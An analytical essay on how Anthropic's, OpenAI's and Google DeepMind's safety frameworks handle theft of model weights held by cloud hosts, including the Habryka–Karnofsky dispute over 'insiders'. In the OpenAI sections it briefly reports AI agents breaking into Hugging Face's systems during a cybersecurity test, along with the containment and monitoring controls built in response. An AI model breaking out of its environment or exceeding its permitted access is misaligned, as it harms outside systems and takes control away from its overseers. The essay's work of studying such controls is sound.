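Habryka read "insiders" as Anthropic's employees or, at most, its contractors. He argued that if Anthropic sends its weights to another company, that company's staff do not become Anthropic's insiders. Otherwise Anthropic could, without breaching its policy, send unencrypted weights to a rival's chief executive in return for a promise not to use them. This example is exaggerated, because the policy also expected Anthropic to minimise access to its weights, but it shows that the exclusion grows with every person who gets access.

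Karnofsky had looked up "insider risk" and found a page from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, that seemed to support a broader meaning. He thought people with authorised access form a natural category, because they are all hard to defend against and a company has its own reasons to vet them and keep their number small. He acknowledged that his reading might be the unusual one.

The policy's wording favours Habryka. Anthropic attached its footnote on insiders to the phrase "internal employees" and dealt with vendors and partners' systems elsewhere. RAND's usage is less clear. As another commenter noticed, its 2024 report gives employees only as an example of insiders, which implies there could be others, though it rarely mentions any.

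Habryka had also consulted between five and fifteen people, many with some background in cybersecurity, which made him confident that Karnofsky's reading was unusual. Answers from Claude and Gemini also supported his view. This is weak evidence, since he chose whom to ask and language models have no access to what Anthropic's drafters had in mind. He was about 75% confident that a neutral judge would side with him.

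The two readings could cover very different numbers of people. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition, as he understood it, would count about 2,000 to 3,000 people as sophisticated insiders, while he and the people he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that most of the people it covered would be inside Anthropic, and that he did not think thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights.

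Habryka did not see why authorisation mattered, because the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which a data-centre manager can have without permission to access the weights themselves. He also saw no reason to expect a thief to stay within their permissions. Karnofsky explained that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights. He had asked around but still did not know why the footnote was worded differently.

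Habryka thought this clarification revived his case. If the exclusion covers only people with authorised access to weights, most managers, technicians and executives at the hosts fall outside it, and Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against them. He thought many of them could get the weights out. He was also surprised that anyone at a host had authorised access, and wondered whether Anthropic included people such as Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, or Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in that group.

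Karnofsky confirmed that he considered host employees with physical access, but without authorised access to weights, to be attackers within the standard's scope. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but added that this was not his decision and that he did not know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. He also said that a theft outside the standard's scope would still be a security incident. Habryka thought it unlikely that the protection was that good, and the discussion ended there.

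By then, Karnofsky and Habryka disagreed less about what Anthropic should do than about what it had promised. Karnofsky was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and wanted security that would stop most opportunistic attackers. Habryka called that reasonable. He thought Anthropic could sensibly decide not to defend against large American competitors, provided it made this clear in the policy. He preferred an explicit exception for major computing providers. Failing that, Anthropic could use a different word for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define "insider".

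### Four attackers under two definitions

The table applies each man's definition to four ways of stealing weights from a host. It uses Karnofsky's definition as he later clarified it.

| Attacker | Habryka: insiders are Anthropic's own people | Karnofsky: insiders include anyone with authorised access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal group that breaks into the host from outside | In scope | In scope |
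| Host technician without authorised access to weights | Probably in scope, as an outside attacker | In scope |
| Host administrator with authorised access to weights | Probably in scope, as an outside attacker | Out of scope |
| Team sent by a host executive | In scope, as corporate espionage | In scope, unless the theft relies on someone with authorised access |

The criminal group is the easiest case. Anthropic's list includes both criminal hackers and organised cybercrime, and a gang that takes over an administrator's account at the host still falls into those categories.

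The technician who copies a model in the server room is also in scope under both definitions. If host staff can be insiders, the footnote's literal wording would exclude the technician, but Karnofsky's clarification brings the technician back into scope. However, Karnofsky made that clarification in a forum comment and did not claim to have the final say.

The definitions clearly disagree only about the administrator. On Bedrock, AWS runs the accounts that hold the models, so some of its staff may need authorised access to do their jobs. The number who have it is unknown. If it is very small, the definitions differ little in practice, although each of these people could do more damage than most of their colleagues.

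The dispute began with the case of the executive's team, and Karnofsky's position on that case is unclear. He first called it out of scope, but his later definition leaves it in scope unless somebody involved has authorised access to the weights. A careful executive would probably recruit such a person to make the theft easier. The attacker would then be both a corporate espionage team, which Anthropic included, and a sophisticated insider, which it excluded. The insider footnote is the more specific provision, which favours exclusion on Karnofsky's definition. On either definition, Anthropic could also argue that the host is one of the ten or so non-state groups it left out.

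For most of a host's staff, then, the two men's definitions lead to the same duty. The remaining question is whether Anthropic is in fact well protected against people who can reach the machines but aren't permitted to handle the weights.

### Physical access and the hardware

One commenter argued that standing next to a server does not let anyone read what is on it. The commenter cited the Nitro System, the hardware and software on which AWS runs customers' virtual machines, and said AWS designed it so that no employee, whatever their privileges, has any technical means of reading customers' data. There is no master account, even for maintenance, and the restrictions are built into the hardware. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found no gaps that would compromise these claims.

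Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. He wrote that with such access to a typical rack running Claude, he would need only a mildly sophisticated team to read the weights unencrypted. He also cited Anthropic's 2025 paper on confidential inference, which describes what data centres would need to protect a model even from someone who tampers with the machines. He said most of the paper's measures were not standard practice, and he took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's hosts fell short of them.

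The paper is only indirect evidence, since a company can research better protection even if its current protection is adequate. NVIDIA's account of its confidential-computing design supports Habryka more strongly, because NVIDIA does not claim that the design stops physical attacks. But neither document describes the machines that run Claude.

The commenter and Habryka were also thinking of different attackers. The commenter described cloud systems that resist individual operators, such as a technician or administrator working alone. Those systems offer less assurance against a team with time to take a machine apart, or an executive who can order engineers to change the system. Nitro protects AWS's customers against AWS's operators, but on Bedrock, AWS's own Bedrock team owns the accounts holding the models. The commenter recommended another AWS paper, on a system called Mantle, but did not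 explain how it applied to Claude. The commenter also offered AWS as an example of any competent cloud company, but NCC Group's findings about AWS are weak evidence about Google or Microsoft.

In the earlier discussion of the issue, a different critic objected that cloud customers rarely have perfect technical protection from their host and also rely on other controls, such as guarded buildings and the host's own programme against insiders. Hosts that run top-secret systems for the American government are presumably good at this. If Anthropic verified that its hosts kept to such controls, the risk from a lone technician would fall considerably. The risk from an executive would fall less, because the people who operate the controls work for the executive's company. Habryka offered a two-to-one bet on what an independent expert would conclude about theft by senior people at a host.

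On the public evidence, Habryka's technical claim is plausible for a team with an executive's backing but unproven for a technician acting alone. He relied on general experience with hardware attacks, while Clinton and Karnofsky relied on controls they could not or did not describe.

### What version 3 changed

Karnofsky had told Habryka that he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify the matter or fit the threat better. He then led the rewrite that Anthropic adopted in February 2026. None of Habryka's suggested remedies appears in the main provisions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which still use the word "insiders" without defining it. Anthropic says there that it plans to log all critical AI development and look for concerning behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". An insider therefore need not be an employee,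 but the passage is about Anthropic's internal work and does not settle whether a host's administrator counts as one.

The rewrite moved the policy towards Karnofsky's view of the threat. For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic now recommends precautions such as central control of third-party applications and software updates to guard against "opportunistic theft". The recommendation does not list attackers or mention corporate espionage. A theft planned by a host's executive is hardly opportunistic, so Habryka would find it difficult to make the same accusation under the new text.

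It still matters what Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are in a host's data centre and whom they can stop, because Anthropic has promised not to weaken them and plans protections at least as strong for models that could help a well-resourced team develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Replacing version 2.2 also does not settle whether Anthropic complied with it while it was in force. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified two passages of version 3 that readers had queried, on automated research and on its freedom to pause development, but neither clarification concerned hosts or insiders.

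When version 3.0 came out, Karnofsky wrote in a personal capacity that people had been confused about what the ASL-3 security standard was meant to achieve. Some believed it was meant to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not extend to sophisticated insiders, and he believed Anthropic probably met that lower bar. This confusion makes it harder to attribute Habryka's reading to carelessness. But Karnofsky was describing the risk from Anthropic's own employees, so his judgement is not direct evidence about staff at a cloud host.

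He had also come to doubt that protecting weights was always the best use of a security team's effort. He wrote that the work on ASL-3 had produced useful controls but may have led Anthropic to neglect ordinary security improvements that help against many kinds of attack. He thought binding commitments were harder to get right than he had once believed and preferred public goals that were ambitious but achievable.

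Habryka praised Karnofsky's clarity and consistency but thought the new version meaningfully broke a promise. Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him to hold the company to the policy's thresholds. Among the security commitments that he said Anthropic could never have met, he listed some of the ASL-3 wording he had disputed in November and the expected ASL-4 defences against state hackers. Karnofsky agreed that Anthropic had no plausible way to achieve the ASL-4 defences in time without pausing development or slowing it to a similar degree, and he took this as a reason to write more flexible plans. Habryka had said in November that he wanted people to pursue forms of governance that did not rely on companies holding themselves to their own policies.

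## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its outside hosts

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not mention cloud hosts. It requires data-centre security, outside audits and supplier checks for OpenAI's more dangerous models, but does not specify whether any of these requirements apply to copies of the models that another company holds. The omission became more important in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the framework's highest level of danger, and offered it through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds.

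### The version in force

In the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (18 December 2023), OpenAI promised to harden its security by the time a model reached High risk, so that nobody could get around its safeguards by stealing the model. It said this might include limiting access to the weights to a small group of named people and running the model only in restricted environments. A rule about restricted environments could have been useful for hosted copies, but OpenAI offered it only as a possibility and did not say whether a host's systems would qualify.

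Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta on 15 April 2025. It covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches the Critical level if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. The main security change from the beta is an appendix that lists the practices OpenAI will require at the High level. None of the twelve entries in OpenAI's change log is specifically about protecting weights or checking suppliers.

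OpenAI has been working on a successor to version 2 since summer 2026. In July, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite and reported that OpenAI insisted its new measures were not simply a reaction to the incident. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI published an overview of its approach, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November, but does not appear to have issued a version 3.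 Version 2 is therefore still the text by which to judge OpenAI's handling of Astra.

### The security controls at the High level

The framework is unclear about how binding these controls are. OpenAI calls the whole appendix illustrative and warns readers not to treat its safeguards as a definitive list. But the security section begins "We will require the following practices for High capability models", and the main text requires security controls that meet this High standard. The specific promise should prevail over the general warning, because otherwise the standard would have no definite content.

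| Group of controls | What OpenAI requires | Application to a host |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Work out how attackers could reach a model, and have the controls assessed regularly | Should include theft at a host, though OpenAI does not mention it |
| Layered defence | Physical and data-centre security, separated networks, isolated workloads, encryption | A host would have to provide much of this |
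| Access | Access strictly limited, logged and reviewed; extra approvals "may" be required | Partial, because the rule on approved devices refers to employees |
| Supply chain | Reputable sources for hardware and software; continuous vetting of third-party suppliers | Depends on whether a host is a "supplier" |
| Operations | Logs watched around the clock, known flaws patched, simulated attacks | Simulated attacks cover OpenAI's corporate, research and product systems |
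| Audits | Regular validation by third-party auditors; main findings summarised publicly | No mention of auditing a host |

The clause on suppliers comes closest to covering hosts, since a company that provides the machines, the building and the staff is a supplier in the ordinary sense. But the clause appears under the heading "Software Supply Chain Integrity", and its examples are hardware, software and code libraries. OpenAI could argue that it covers products OpenAI buys and installs, not places it sends its models. Even if the clause covers hosts, OpenAI could vet a host by studying its audit reports, without obtaining any right to inspect a data centre.

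OpenAI's promise of independent audits raises a similar problem. If a host controls the locks on the server room, OpenAI's auditor must either inspect the host or rely on the host's own auditor, and OpenAI does not say which. It does refer to established standards, including ISO 27001 and FedRAMP, the American government's programme for approving cloud services, and large hosts commonly hold certificates under such standards. A certificate is good evidence about a host's general controls, but it does not show who can open an account that holds OpenAI's weights.

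OpenAI aims to protect against "external and internal adversaries", whereas Anthropic lists the attackers it has in mind. OpenAI's wording covers a technician in the server room whether or not a host's staff count as insiders. This avoids the dispute Anthropic had with Habryka but makes the commitment harder to test. Habryka could point to a listed group that he thought likely to succeed, while a critic of OpenAI would have to find a required practice that was missing or plainly inadequate.

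OpenAI requires appropriate security controls while it is still developing a High-capability model, so if it trains the model on a partner's machines, the controls should apply there from the start.

### What version 2 requires of OpenAI and of a host

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework does not directly bind hosts, so any duty on Microsoft or Amazon to protect OpenAI's weights has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a promise such as the framework Microsoft has published for its own models. A flow-down clause, which would write OpenAI's High controls into its hosting contracts, would make it easier to monitor a supplier continuously, but OpenAI has not promised one. It also does not commit to obtaining a right to audit its hosts or prompt notice of a break-in.

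OpenAI's own obligation remains, and it is better read as covering hosted copies. OpenAI attaches the controls to High models without limiting them to models on its own systems. It also requires data-centre security, which it can't provide for a model on Azure unless the requirement covers Microsoft's data centres. The appendix's references to employees and to OpenAI's own systems suggest that it was written mainly with OpenAI's premises in mind. But if the controls applied only there, a thief could avoid all of them by stealing the host's copy.

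Suppose the technician steals a High model from a host's data centre. The theft alone would not put OpenAI in breach, because OpenAI promised security practices, not that every theft would be prevented. But if nobody had restricted or logged the technician's access to the weights, OpenAI would have failed to ensure a practice it said it would require. The host would have broken no commitment under the framework, even though only the host could have fixed the problem.

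OpenAI's internal procedure should reveal such a weakness before a model is released. Staff have to compile a Safeguards Report listing the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, which should obviously include theft from a host, and the security controls that address each one. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the report and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

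The procedure also applies when OpenAI changes how it deploys an existing model so significantly that an earlier report no longer reasonably applies. OpenAI's examples include allowing customers to fine-tune a model and releasing its weights. Giving a second host a full copy is not among the examples, but it should reasonably count because a new group of people could then reach the weights. To protect safety or intellectual property, OpenAI may redact or summarise what it publishes about safeguards, so outsiders may never learn whether it carried out such a review when its models arrived on Bedrock.

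### "Unreleased" weights in the governance framework

OpenAI has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. When it announced this framework on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer framework is more specific about model weights. OpenAI says it encrypts them in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, and requires more than one person to approve access. It also says that access controls and inspections protect the physical security of "hosting infrastructure".

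That phrase could well include a cloud host's data centres, and if it does, it is the closest thing to a public statement about them in either of OpenAI's frameworks. It does not specify who carries out the inspections. OpenAI could send its own inspectors, or the host could inspect itself and report the results, but the two approaches would give OpenAI very different levels of assurance.

The scope of these protections is also unclear, because they are for "unreleased model weights". OpenAI may mean any weights that it has not published for download, which would include Astra's, since customers can use Astra but cannot download it. Or it may mean the weights of models that it has not yet launched, in which case the protections would lapse when a model went on sale. OpenAI's earlier usage gives some support to the second, narrower meaning. In a February 2025 account of its voluntary commitments,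 OpenAI (2025) wrote of protecting its research infrastructure, including "proprietary and unreleased model weights". If "unreleased" meant only that the weights were not public, "proprietary" would add little.

The broader meaning still makes more sense, because it would be perverse for a framework to remove protection just as copies of a model went out to several hosts. OpenAI also lists model weights in general among the critical assets its security programme exists to protect. The programme aligns with several international standards, including ISO 27017, which deals specifically with cloud services.

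The document is narrower on insiders. OpenAI promises to screen and train its personnel, defined as "employees and contractors". The term "contractors" more naturally refers to people who work for OpenAI under contract than to everyone Amazon employs in a data centre, although a host is a contractor in a loose sense. OpenAI names two of its own companies, one American and one Irish, as responsible for complying with the law, and assigns none of that responsibility to a host.

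### Astra and the missing Critical standard

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model has Critical cyber capabilities if, for example, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

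Version 2 contains no security controls for a Critical model. Instead, OpenAI committed to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also wrote that it expected, but did not promise, to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. OpenAI published no such update before it released Astra.

In August, OpenAI announced isolated test environments, restricted network access, and stronger protection and encryption for model weights. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI can reasonably argue that these requirements were the missing standard, since version 2 does not require it to publish the standard or put it in the framework. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until the standard was complete, not just the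 work that fell short. The detailed requirements are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were complete or whether they applied to copies at a host.

In the August announcement, OpenAI committed to giving "recommended security controls" to third-party testing partners that run its riskier evaluations. A recommendation is weaker than a requirement, but OpenAI did acknowledge that its partners' environments mattered. It made no similar statement about the companies that would soon hold Astra to sell access to it.

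OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August. It required stronger isolation for workloads that run code written by a model, and it redesigned its network controls so that one compromised component could not by itself open a route to the internet. It removed some shared services and standing privileges. For two weeks it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Many Astra workloads were still on hold while staff moved them to the new environments.

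OpenAI designed these controls mainly to stop a capable model from breaking out, as its agents had done in July. They also hinder theft, because an outside thief needs a network route to get the weights out. They offer less protection against a host's administrator, who may control the machine that runs the isolated environment, or against a technician who can carry a copy out of the building.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It organised its reasoning around two dangers, malicious people using the model and the model acting without authorisation, and did not discuss theft of the weights as a separate danger.

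Most of OpenAI's case against malicious use of Astra assumes that nobody has stolen the model. OpenAI relies on programs that screen requests, on monitoring of suspicious accounts, and on limiting the most advanced cyber capabilities to selected users. Astra also refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to defeat its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these safeguards would stop a thief with a private copy. A convincing case for releasing Astra through outside hosts would therefore have to explain why the hosts' copies are secure, and *Path to Astra* does not address this.

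The launch documents of 3 September come closer to covering outside hosts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company encrypted Astra's checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, as part of securing "our internal development and deployment". The corresponding section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds stricter access controls and says these safeguards apply to all use of Astra with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Taken alone, that would include customers' use on Amazon's Bedrock. But the section is about Astra inside OpenAI, so it is weak evidence that Amazon or Microsoft must apply the safeguards.

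One safeguard does apply outside OpenAI, which added monitoring for unauthorised behaviour by the model to all tool-using work in what it calls "our external deployment of Astra". It is unclear whether this includes Bedrock, where AWS operates the models and developers cannot see the logs. If it does, AWS must either run the monitoring for OpenAI or give OpenAI the information it needs to do so. OpenAI would then have persuaded a host to accept at least one operating condition, though that condition would cover Astra's behaviour and not who can copy the model.

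| Measure for Astra | Where OpenAI applied it | Requirement for hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted checkpoints and stricter access | Internal development and deployment | None stated |
| Isolated workloads and networks | Research environments | None stated |
| Pause on work that fell short | Internal activities | None stated |
| Security controls for testing partners | Outside evaluations | Not applicable; recommendations to testers only |
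| Monitoring of the model's behaviour | Internal use and external deployment | Possibly, if "external deployment" includes hosts |

OpenAI's November overview has the same emphasis. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the overview, reports that OpenAI now keeps the environments where it trains frontier models off the live internet and separates them with several barriers, including "cloud boundaries". OpenAI has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the summary. Both measures show that OpenAI can impose technical limits on machines used for its own research. The summary does not describe an equivalent control for models that a host operates.

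### The agreements with hosts

Little is public about the security terms OpenAI has agreed with Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle or its other hosts, and neither *Path to Astra* nor the safety overview mentions any. When Microsoft and OpenAI revised their partnership in October 2025, they announced that Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but did not describe how Microsoft had to guard the weights. They have since changed their agreement. A host licensed to use a model may be entitled to make copies that would be theft at another host, so the terms affect what counts as a breach as well as who is liable for it. The terms for training sites may matter just as much. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, reported that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Texas site of Stargate, the data-centre programme OpenAI runs with Oracle and other partners.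 If this single press report is right, Astra's weights were in a building shared with partners before OpenAI knew how dangerous the model was. OpenAI's August requirements would then have depended on those partners cooperating, or at least not undermining the requirements.

### Criticism of the framework and OpenAI's response

The blog AI Lab Watch, which follows developers' safety practices, reviewed version 2 of the framework in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It judged the new version clearly better than the beta and more sensibly organised, but badly underspecified. It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally do not state how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

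The objection is especially strong for weights that other companies hold. OpenAI could require encryption, access controls and supplier checks at every host without establishing whether those measures would stop a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service or one dishonest administrator. METR compared three developers' policies and found that each developer committed to securing weights against increasingly sophisticated adversaries as capabilities grew. In version 2, OpenAI describes only the High level of security in any detail and does not rank the adversaries that level should defeat. OpenAI could fairly reply that a list of practices is easier to audit than a claim about what an intelligence service can do, but this defence would be stronger if OpenAI specified which practices its hosts must follow.

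OpenAI has not answered the criticism directly in its main statements on the framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, OpenAI claimed to have set stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risks and to have given clearer guidance on how it does so. The guidance is clearer about procedure, specifying who writes a report and who reviews it, but it sets no required level of confidence. In August 2026 OpenAI accepted that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Its reasons were the behaviour of its models and the risks of training them, not security at its hosts. By late September it wanted developers to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, ideally a full argument from evidence that the risks were acceptable. Such an argument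 could cover the data centre where the run takes place, but OpenAI has not committed to including it.

OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders examine its work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. According to ITPro, they will study whether the models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch them if they did not. None is assigned to check how Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle protects the weights. The assessors may receive access to model checkpoints, so OpenAI has to consider their security as well.

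## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Google's own cloud

Google trains and serves Gemini, its main family of AI models, mostly on its own machines, so it is both developer and host for most copies of the weights. None of the four versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a clause on partners' systems. But Gemini can also run on machines in other organisations' buildings, and Google's cloud hosts Claude, a competitor to Gemini.

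Google trained Argon, its newest frontier model, on TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself, according to the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. If the technician copied Argon from a Google data centre, they would clearly count as an "insider", because they would work for the developer. Google would not need a flow-down clause either, since it can vet the staff, search their bags and read the logs itself. However, no other company has an interest in checking how Google protects Gemini's weights. Anthropic, as a customer of AWS, can press it for evidence about its controls and withhold its next model if the answers are poor.

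### How the security levels changed

Google DeepMind defined five security levels, numbered 0 to 4, in version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 May 2024. It roughly matched each level above 0 to a level on the scale in an interim version of RAND's report. Level 0 meant ordinary industry controls. At level 2, hardly anyone outside the core research team could access the raw weights on their own. At level 4, people generally could not access the weights, and Google would train and serve its most valuable models on dedicated groups of TPUs with confidential computing. Google DeepMind did not say in version 1.0 which dangerous capabilities called for which level, but no later version is as specific about the machines that should hold the weights.

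Zach Stein-Perlman, who later raised the question of Anthropic's hosts, criticised the framework the next day in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (2024). He noted that the company often used the word "aim" and never used "commit". He thought the text was too imprecise to commit to, because it did not tie specific safeguards to the results of risk assessments. He was also disappointed that some people could access the weights on their own at every level except the highest.

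A DeepMind researcher, evidently Rohin Shah, answered him in the comments. Another comment credits "Rohin" with a point from the reply, and Google DeepMind lists Shah among the framework's developers. Shah wrote that the company preferred to try the framework out for a while before making commitments. He added that Google already had some of the measures in RAND's third level, including an insider-threat programme and advanced simulated attacks, though he did not personally know the details.

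Google DeepMind (2025) dealt with one of these complaints in version 2.0 of its framework, released on 4 February 2025. It replaced its own security levels with RAND's and recommended one for each Critical Capability Level, its term for a threshold of dangerous capability.

| Version | Models that help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber attacks | Models that substantially accelerate AI research | Models that fully automate AI research |
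|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | No level assigned | No level assigned | No level assigned |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Level 2+ | SL3 | SL4 |

Since version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind has adopted the goals and principles behind RAND's security levels but not the benchmarks, RAND's lists of concrete measures. It can therefore recommend SL3 without adopting RAND's supply-chain security benchmark, which would cover an outside host holding the weights.

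Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added a threshold, also at SL2, for models that can manipulate people on a large scale. It also gave examples of measures for each level, including physical security and secure storage of models for SL2. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced this version in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* without discussing its security levels. They did not mention the new security level when they updated the announcement for version 3.1.

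Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, appears to still be in force. It is the latest version listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, uses a category of lower risk thresholds that version 3.1 introduced.

### What Security Level 2+ adds

Google DeepMind starts from RAND's SL2, which doesn't cover insiders, and adds protection against them and "well-resourced non-state external actors". Its suggested measures include dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks for people with sensitive access, simulations of attacks by well-resourced adversaries, and staff who hunt for intruders and respond to incidents around the clock.

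These are close to the attackers RAND puts at SL3. But Google DeepMind lists measures to prevent "unilateral access", or access by one person acting alone, among its examples for SL3 and not for Level 2+, which affects the technician. A model that greatly helps with cyberattacks could therefore be secured at the recommended level while some employees could still open its weights without a colleague's approval. Background checks and an insider-risk team make theft by such a person less likely, but they don't physically prevent it. Stein-Perlman's complaint from 2024 still applies to these models.

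Level 2+ may also have changed the framework's text more than Google's practice. Shah said Google already had two of its main examples in 2024, a programme against insider threats and advanced simulated attacks. Writing them down is still useful, because outsiders can now ask whether Google applies them to a particular model.

Google DeepMind's stated reasons for choosing the security level have hardly changed since version 3.0, even though the level went up. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help have limited resources and are unlikely to be capable thieves. That is a weak argument for a low level, because a capable thief could pass the weights on, and the company says a leak could be highly damaging. The company also judges potential thieves by their resources, when access may matter more, since the technician needs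 very little money.

For cyberattacks, the company accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but expects automated defence and society's adaptation to limit the harm. It concludes that stronger security is probably not worth the burden on innovation. This argument is more persuasive if defenders already have a comparable model and know about the theft than if a state steals the weights quietly and uses them before anyone adapts.

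The new level became relevant within months, when Google could not rule out that Argon, without its safeguards, was approaching the thresholds for cyberattacks and for biological information, according to thezvi. Both thresholds call for Level 2+, though Google did not say that Argon had reached them. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", according to a heading in its report, which suggests that the SL3 recommendation does not yet apply. In the 217-page report, the chapter on safety and security mitigations has headings on training, filters, monitoring, control of the model's behaviour and trusted users, but none on theft of the weights.

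### Recommendations and Google's own decisions

Each level is Google DeepMind's recommendation for the minimum security that "the field of frontier AI should apply" to a model with a given capability. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls security a collective-action problem, because strong security slows research and one developer's precautions do much less good if a thief can take an equally capable model from a rival.

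Google does use the recommended security levels in its own decisions. Under version 3.1, when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google DeepMind accepts the risk of developing or deploying it further only if the weights have the recommended level of security "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". Google may reach that assessment because its existing protections match those other developers apply to similar models. It may also decide that publishing the weights would do more good than harm. Google has therefore committed to judging whether security is adequate, with the recommended level as the default, but not to meeting that level.

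The comparison with other developers is the weakest part of this test. If two companies both followed it, each could justify weaker security by pointing to the other, which would worsen the collective-action problem. Version 3.0 had similar wording but introduced its conditions with "for example". Version 3.1 drops those words, which makes the conditions firmer, but also adds existing protections as a reason for finding the security adequate.

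Google has also become vaguer about when it would halt work on a model. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind said it would put development or deployment on hold, or add further protocols, if a model reached a warning threshold before the right protections were ready. In version 2.0, a response plan "may" involve a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no such sentence, although a model that fails the test of acceptable risk should presumably not go ahead.

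A member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reviewed the latest version in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer welcomed Level 2+, particularly because AI companies increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk, but thought the framework still relied on Google's internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders. Google says it will involve external experts "as needed" without saying when, in what role or with what information. It also does not say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might approve a response plan, but version 3.1 names none.

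The reviewer writes in the summary that Google "commits to" the higher standard, which overstates what Google promises in the text. thezvi is more accurate, writing that all three large developers' practical decisions have seemed reasonable so far, but that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

For hosted weights, the lack of outside review may matter more than the framework's wording. An outside expert who could see Google's reasoning might ask whether the security assessment covered every copy of a model or only those in Google's own buildings. Without such a review, the public depends on what Google chooses to report.

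### Gemini outside Google's data centres

No version of the framework addresses copies of Gemini that another organisation holds with Google's agreement. The framework discusses theft and, from version 2.0 on, the open release of weights for anyone to download. Neither case covers a copy that Google delivers to one customer who is supposed to keep it secret.

Google Distributed Cloud puts Google's model weights in someone else's server room. It brings Google's cloud software, including Gemini, to machines on a customer's own premises, which suits governments and companies that do not want their data to leave the building. The customer controls physical access to the machines and employs the technicians there, whoever operates the software.

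The text supports two readings of what Google owes in that case. One is that the framework covers every copy of the model, since Google DeepMind applies its test to "the model weights" without limiting it to weights in Google's data centres, and a thief who copies the weights from a customer's machine gets the same model. The other is that it covers only copies on Google's own infrastructure, since the company says it achieves its security through "Google's common security infrastructure" and promises to test infrastructure "at Google". The first reading is better, for the same reason as with OpenAI's controls. But because the levels are recommendations with a broad exception, Google could accept weaker protection at a customer's site without breaching the framework, provided it judged that protection adequate.

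To apply Level 2+ at such a site, Google would have to make sure the customer checked the backgrounds of people who could reach the machines. If the site had no internet connection, Google's security staff could not monitor it remotely around the clock, so the customer would have to monitor it or admit someone who could. Google could also seal the weights in protected hardware and keep control of the keys, or decline to install its most dangerous models there. The framework requires none of these steps, nor does it require models above a certain threshold to stay in Google's own data centres.

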